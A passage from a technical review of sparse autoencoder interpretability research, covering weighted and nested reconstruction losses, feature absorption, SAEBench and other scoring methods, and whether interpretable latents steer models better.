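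No choice of loss could recover the true strengths in this example, because 1.0 and 0.8 produce the same activation as 0.2 and 0. Cui and colleagues aim for a better result on average by giving each coordinate of the activation a weight γ:

L = γ₁²(x₁ − x̂₁)² + γ₂²(x₂ − x̂₂)² + …

Their rule gives weights near 1 to coordinates with little interference between concepts and smaller weights to coordinates that mix many. Interference can't be observed in a real model, so they use variance as a stand-in and set each coordinate's weight to its variance raised to a power α. With α = 1, a coordinate with variance 4 gets four times the weight of one with variance 1, and the same error on it adds 16 times as much to the loss.

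They tested the method on TopK SAEs for all 12 layers of Pythia-160M, scoring latents by how accurately a language model could predict their activations from automated explanations. With α = 1, average accuracy rose from 76.1% to 79.8%, and every layer improved, by between 0.8 and 6.9 percentage points. With α = 0.5, the average gain was only 1.4 points, and two layers got slightly worse. On synthetic data, the new loss also brought the latents closer to the true concepts when many concepts were present at once, with about the same reconstruction error.

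The gains are consistent but modest, and the theory supports them only loosely. It shows that when the SAE already has the ideal directions, suitable weights can bring the value of the loss closer to the error in the true concepts, but not that training on the weighted loss leads to those directions. Weighting by variance could also backfire in models with massive activations, where a few coordinates already dominate the squared error. No set of weights helps in the two-concept example, because the mixed latent has zero error in every coordinate, which weighting can't change.

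### Are they really two concepts?

All these results depend on a list of true concepts, and nobody has such a list for a language model. Mencattini and colleagues acknowledge that this makes polysemanticity impossible to measure directly in practice. The choice of list can even reverse which latents count as mixed. In the two-concept example, suppose the list contains a single concept with direction (0.71, 0.71). The "mixed" latent then has a polysemanticity of 0, and the two "pure" latents score 0.5 each. The activations are the same under either list, so we can't use them to tell which list is right.

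One reply to the theory is therefore that concepts which always occur together may be a single unit for the model. If the later layers only use the sum of the two coordinates, describing A and B separately adds a distinction that the model doesn't use. Work on parameter decomposition similarly counts pieces of the weights that always act together as one mechanism, because this gives a shorter description.

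The reply fails if later layers use the two coordinates separately, for example with one attention head reading only the first and another only the second. It also fails if A and B always occur together in the SAE's training text but not elsewhere. The target model may have learned from other text to distinguish them, and a merged latent would then reflect the SAE's sample instead of the model. To check, a researcher can change one coordinate at a time, or find inputs with only one of the concepts, and see whether the model's predictions respond differently.

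Absorption is harder to defend in this way, because "starts with S" often occurs without "short", and removing the "starts with S" direction from the "short" latent eliminated that latent's effect on the spelling task. However, Cui and colleagues suggest treating a general concept as a sum of specific ones, so that "blue" is the sum of "blue circle", "blue square" and "blue triangle". On that view, a "short" latent that includes the word's first letter is a reasonable unit, and the mistake is to assume that latent 6510 covers every word beginning with S. Chanin and colleagues suggest that absorption could help researchers discover which concepts imply others. But anyone who uses latent 6510 to detect words beginning with S will still miss "short".

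## What happens to interpretability when the objective changes

To find out whether a new objective makes latents more interpretable, researchers need a way to score interpretability, which is hard. For example, the "starts with S" latent does not activate on "short", yet it would get a nearly perfect score on most standard tests.

### Scoring interpretability

In *automated explanation scoring*, a language model describes what activates a latent, and the score is how accurately a language model judge can use that description to predict which new texts activate the latent. The description "words starting with S" would score well even if the latent doesn't activate on some of those words. The new texts are a mix of random texts and texts that activate the latent, so these exceptions would rarely affect the score.

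A latent that responds to two unrelated things can also score well. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) use the example of a latent that responds to both "Socrates" and "Los Angeles". Suppose half the test texts activate it, split evenly between the two. Changing the description from "Socrates" to "Socrates or Los Angeles" raises accuracy from 75% to 100% without making the latent any less polysemantic. A test of only random texts is even less informative. A latent this rare might not activate on any of them, so a judge that always answers "no" would get a perfect score with any description.

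Yes-or-no predictions also leave out how strongly a latent activates. For 80 artificial latents, Zhang and Wang compared a correct explanation with one that swapped the strong and moderate activations. Yes-or-no scoring rated the correct explanation higher for at most 22 of them. Their own test, in which the judge ranks three texts by activation, rated it higher for all 80.

*Intruder detection* needs no description, because the judge only has to pick out the one text that doesn't activate the latent. The Socrates latent should do worse here, since the texts that activate it have less in common. But the "starts with S" latent would pass again, because the test doesn't cover words on which a latent wrongly stays off.

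*Sparse probing* starts from a labelled concept instead of a latent. Researchers find the few latents whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the concept, then train a simple classifier on them. If a latent activates on 95% of the words that start with S and on no others, a classifier using it alone is 97.5% accurate on a balanced test. Researchers need an *absorption test* to look directly for the 5% of words the latent misses, and the standard one covers only first letters.

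### Where better reconstruction helps

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) evaluated more than 200 SAEs using explanation scoring, sparse probing, an absorption test, and the editing and removal tasks that Karvonen used to assess end-to-end training. They trained seven designs on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and of Pythia-160M, with about 4,000 to 65,000 latents and an L0 between 20 and 1,000.

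ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty had the lowest fidelity, measured by loss recovered, and the worst scores on absorption, RAVEL (editing one fact without changing others), spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP). But ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 were the best at detecting concepts with a single latent.

Among the better designs, fidelity was a poor guide to interpretability. Gated SAEs recovered more of the loss but consistently had worse absorption than p-annealing SAEs, whose sparsity penalty gradually becomes more like a count of active latents. Single-latent probing scores hardly differed between designs, although every SAE clearly did better than a classifier using a single coordinate of the residual stream.

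The effect of better reconstruction also depended on what produced it. A larger dictionary raised both loss recovered and explanation scores, but it made absorption worse and lowered SCR scores for most designs. A higher L0 also improved reconstruction and reduced absorption, but it often made latents harder to explain. So two SAEs with the same reconstruction error can have opposite weaknesses if one has a larger dictionary and the other allows more latents to be active.

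Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise, but RAVEL and TPP scores were best at L0 values above 400. They also argue against combining the tests into one number, because any choice of weights would be arbitrary.

### Nested reconstruction losses

The clearest disagreement between fidelity and the other tests came from *Matryoshka* SAEs, named after the Russian nesting dolls. Their loss adds up the reconstruction errors of several dictionaries, each contained in the next:

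L = ‖x − x̂(first m₁ latents)‖² + ‖x − x̂(first m₂ latents)‖² + … + ‖x − x̂(all latents)‖²

The first latents therefore have to reconstruct the activation as well as they can without the others, which discourages absorption. Suppose "starts with S" has direction (1, 0) and the rest of what the model represents about "short" has direction (0, 1), so the activation on "short" is (1, 1). Let the first dictionary contain only the general latent, and the second contain both:

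| Solution on "short" | Error with the general latent only | Error with both latents | Nested loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| General latent off, specific latent writes (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| General latent writes (1, 0), specific latent writes (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A standard SAE has zero squared error in both cases, so its sparsity rule favours the first solution, which uses one latent instead of two. The nested loss favours the second. This preference also helps explain why Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct less accurately at a given L0, since the extra latent active on "short" can't be used to represent something else.

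In SAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs with 65,000 latents came fifth out of seven designs on loss recovered at an L0 below 100. But at an L0 between 40 and 200, they had the best scores on absorption, RAVEL, single-latent probing, SCR and TPP. Karvonen and colleagues report a lead of 30 to 40% on absorption and SCR. Matryoshka SAEs were the only design whose separation of concepts generally improved as the dictionary grew.

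The absorption result is partly a check that the training worked, because the loss penalises absorption directly. The RAVEL and SCR results are stronger evidence, since nothing in the loss resembles those tasks. But the advantage often disappeared above an L0 of 200, and there was no advantage on SCR for Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because such a small model represents the tested concepts weakly.

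Nested training doesn't always reduce fidelity. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) nests the number of active latents instead of the dictionary, training one SAE to work with any number up to 128. At an L0 of 128, the SAE's explanation score was almost the same as at 32, and its variance explained was among the best for that sparsity. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained separately for each limit tended to be less interpretable at 128.

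### Neighbouring patches in images

*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou et al., 2026) keeps the usual squared error and changes the complexity term. The paper studies DINOv2, an image model from Meta that divides a picture into patches and computes an activation for each. A standard SAE's loss treats every patch separately, so shuffling the patches doesn't change it. A latent that covers an area of grass without gaps therefore has no advantage over several latents that each cover scattered pieces of it.

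The *Spatial-SAE* divides the dictionary into two groups. The first represents what a patch shares with its surroundings, and the group's activations depend only on the neighbouring patches. The second represents the rest. Two additional penalties encourage neighbouring patches to have similar activations in the first group and different ones in the second.

Four types of SAE were tested on photographs with every region labeled. For TopK, the best single latent for each kind of region reached 65.4% of a linear classifier's F1 score, compared with 57.5% for the standard SAE. A language model also rated the latents as more consistent in meaning for all four types.

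They call the loss of fidelity modest, which is fairer for broad image structure than for fine detail. The standard SAE explained 0.11 more of the variance in patterns that change slowly across the image and 0.37 more in patterns that change quickly. Variance explained doesn't measure whether DINOv2 uses the missing detail.

Labelled regions are continuous areas, so tests based on them favour a method that encourages continuous areas. The experiments on artificial data are more convincing because the true concepts are known. Over 300 settings, the TopK and BatchTopK versions always recovered the concepts better than standard SAEs but reconstructed less accurately. The JumpReLU version reconstructed better in every setting and nearly always recovered the concepts better, so better recovery doesn't require worse reconstruction.

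### Local and end-to-end training

All of these objectives still match activations. Bushnaq and colleagues used intruder detection to compare activation matching with training on the final predictions. They tested VPD subcomponents, per-layer transcoders and cross-layer transcoders, and trained both kinds of transcoder locally and end to end. VPD scored about as well as the locally trained transcoders and better than the end-to-end ones, so the same kinds of transcoder scored better when trained locally.

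VPD was competitive only after Bushnaq and colleagues changed the definition of an active subcomponent. Its scores were much lower when they counted any causal importance above zero, and improved drastically when they required an importance above 0.1. They justify this threshold by pointing out that dropping the less important subcomponents barely affects the model's predictions. The threshold also makes the comparison fairer in one respect, because the BatchTopK rule in their transcoders already discards weak activations. But VPD's raw importances include many weak values with no clear pattern, which anyone using the decomposition has to filter out.

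The test also says less about the subcomponents themselves than it might seem to. A separate network calculates the importances, and a subcomponent can respond strongly to an input while having an importance of zero because later layers suppress its effect. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore define a second measure, the *subcomponent activation*:

a = ‖u‖(v · x)

where x is the input to the weight matrix and u and v are the subcomponent's two vectors. They find that subcomponents tend to have coherent patterns on both measures, but the intruder test uses only the importances.

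The transcoder result seems to conflict with that of Braun and colleagues, who found no loss of interpretability at similar L0 when they trained SAEs on the final predictions. Several differences between the experiments could explain the apparent conflict.

One difference between the experiments is the number of layers replaced. Braun and colleagues inserted a single SAE, while Bushnaq and colleagues trained most of their end-to-end transcoders with all four MLP layers replaced. Transcoders trained together can learn to correct each other's errors, which can't happen with a single SAE, and a latent that makes such corrections needn't correspond to any concept.

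A transcoder has to compute a layer's output, while an SAE only has to copy its input vector. This difference may also make end-to-end training harder for transcoders, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the locally trained transcoders did well.

The tests also differ. Braun and colleagues scored explanations only on strongly activating texts, where latents usually look most coherent. VPD's improvement after filtering out weak values shows how much those values can affect an interpretability score, so a test that excludes them could miss a real difference.

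The most important difference may be the loss. Braun and colleagues' interpretability comparison covered only SAEs trained with the downstream term, which also have to match activations in later layers. Their pure end-to-end SAEs learned different dictionaries from different random seeds, as did the end-to-end transcoders. If many dictionaries can produce the right predictions, little in the training favors one that people can understand. On this view, the problem is that the intermediate activations are unconstrained, not that the loss uses KL divergence.

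Two results complicate this explanation. Karvonen's end-to-end SAEs had squared error in their loss throughout training and still did worse on several SAEBench tasks. When Cao and colleagues added a local term to VPD, its intruder scores rose only slightly. Matching activations may be necessary for interpretable parts, but it isn't enough. Running the intruder test on Braun and colleagues' pure end-to-end SAEs would help settle the question, because those SAEs replace only one layer and have no downstream term.

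### Are interpretable latents more useful?

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs with better explanation scores are also better for *steering*, or adding a latent's direction to the model's activations to change what it writes. They trained 90 SAEs on three models from the Gemma and Qwen families, using five designs and six levels of sparsity.

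For each SAE, they steered with 100 latents, such as adding the "cake" latent to make a model mention cake. A judge rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give a score of 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so a method can't score well by repeating "cake" endlessly.

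Wang and colleagues then checked every pair of SAEs to see whether the more interpretable one also steered better. Their measure, Kendall's coefficient, is 1 if this is always true, 0 if there is no relationship and −1 if the opposite is always true. They got 0.298, which means the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs, ignoring ties.

The relationship was stronger for sparser SAEs. The coefficient was 0.54 at an L0 of about 50, 0.18 at 160 and 320, and slightly negative at 520 and 820. So the overall relationship is weak partly because it includes SAEs with more active latents than people normally use. But there are only 15 SAEs at each L0 level, spread over three language models, and only the coefficient at 50 was clearly different from zero.

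A weak relationship makes sense because the two scores measure different things. The explanation score measures whether people can tell when a latent turns on, which depends on its encoder, while steering uses only the decoder direction. A latent can turn on for a clear reason and still have a decoder direction that barely affects the output.

Wang and colleagues also tried choosing latents by how much amplifying them changes the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This raised steering scores by an average of 52.5% over the best existing selection method based on the model's output, and the correlation between steering scores and interpretability fell to about zero. They conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the most effective latents. This conclusion may be too strong, because selecting only latents that steer well leaves less variation in steering for interpretability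 to predict.

### Doubts about the scores

Heap and colleagues had already shown that explanation scores can be about as high for a network with random weights as for a trained one. Mencattini and colleagues used their theory of polysemanticity to test nine SAEBench scores. If one SAE has both a lower L0 and a lower error than another, they expect it to be at least as polysemantic. They counted how often each score implied the opposite, and also measured its rank correlation with the expected order. For TopK SAEs on Gemma, some of the results were:

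| Score | Pairs in the wrong order | Correlation with expected order |
|---|---|---|
| Automated explanation | 89% | −0.68 |
| Unlearning | 76% | −0.54 |
| Feature splitting | 44% | 0.21 |
| Sparse probing | 35% | 0.19 |

A perfect measure would put 0% in the wrong order, and a random one would put 50%. Absorption and TPP were close to random. On ReLU SAEs, every score except feature splitting tended to move in the wrong direction.

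Mencattini and colleagues infer that none of the scores clearly tracks polysemanticity, and that explanation scoring, the most expensive, is the worst. But their test is stricter than their theorem, which concerns the lowest polysemanticity that any SAE could reach within given limits on L0 and error. The test compares individual SAEs, which may be far from that minimum. A badly trained SAE can easily have a higher error and be more polysemantic without contradicting the theorem.

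Dictionary size could cause the same problem. Among fully trained TopK SAEs of one size, a lower L0 almost always means a higher error. Pairs in which one SAE is better on both, or has the same L0 and a lower error, therefore probably differ mostly in dictionary size or training. SAEBench found that larger dictionaries have both lower error and better explanation scores, and the test would count this as a failure of the explanation score. But larger dictionaries may really have purer latents, since fewer concepts have to share a latent. The 89% is therefore weak evidence against explanation scoring, although the lack of agreement among the nine scores is still a problem.

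Benchmarks can also agree without independently confirming each other. For example, *CE-Bench* (2025) adds two scores of its own and applies a penalty based on sparsity. Its results align closely with SAEBench's, but the strength of the penalty was tuned for agreement with existing methods.

Zhang and Wang also object that benchmarks usually give every latent equal weight, although a few latents account for much of the activation. Suppose 10 latents out of 1,000 supply 30% of the total activation and score 0.5, while the rest score 0.9. The plain average is 0.896, but weighting by activation gives 0.78. In the more than 600 SAEs they evaluated, the 10 most frequently active latents supplied a median of 7.8% of the activation on an input, and in some SAEs more than 30%.

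Zhang and Wang ranked the latents in each SAE by their average share of the activation and applied their three-text ordering test. The judge got the order exactly right 61.8% of the time for the top quarter and 64.1% for the rest, where guessing would give 17%. The gap was small on average, but about 5 to 6 percentage points for TopK and BatchTopK SAEs and 4 for Matryoshka SAEs. Gated and JumpReLU SAEs had no significant gap. Zhang and Wang describe the top quarter as the latents that contribute most to the model's computation, but a large share of the SAE's activation doesn't guarantee a large effect on the model's output.

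The top quarter also had more near-duplicates, meaning latents whose decoder directions have a cosine similarity above 0.7. In one SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent responds to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose". The first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active together only 7 times. When Zhang and Wang added each latent's direction where neither was naturally active, both raised the score of the same next token, "aim", by similar amounts (0.56 and 0.61). They call this *feature sharding*. Both latents could get high explanation scores, because each is active in a context that is easy to describe, but those scores would not show that the two do almost the same thing.
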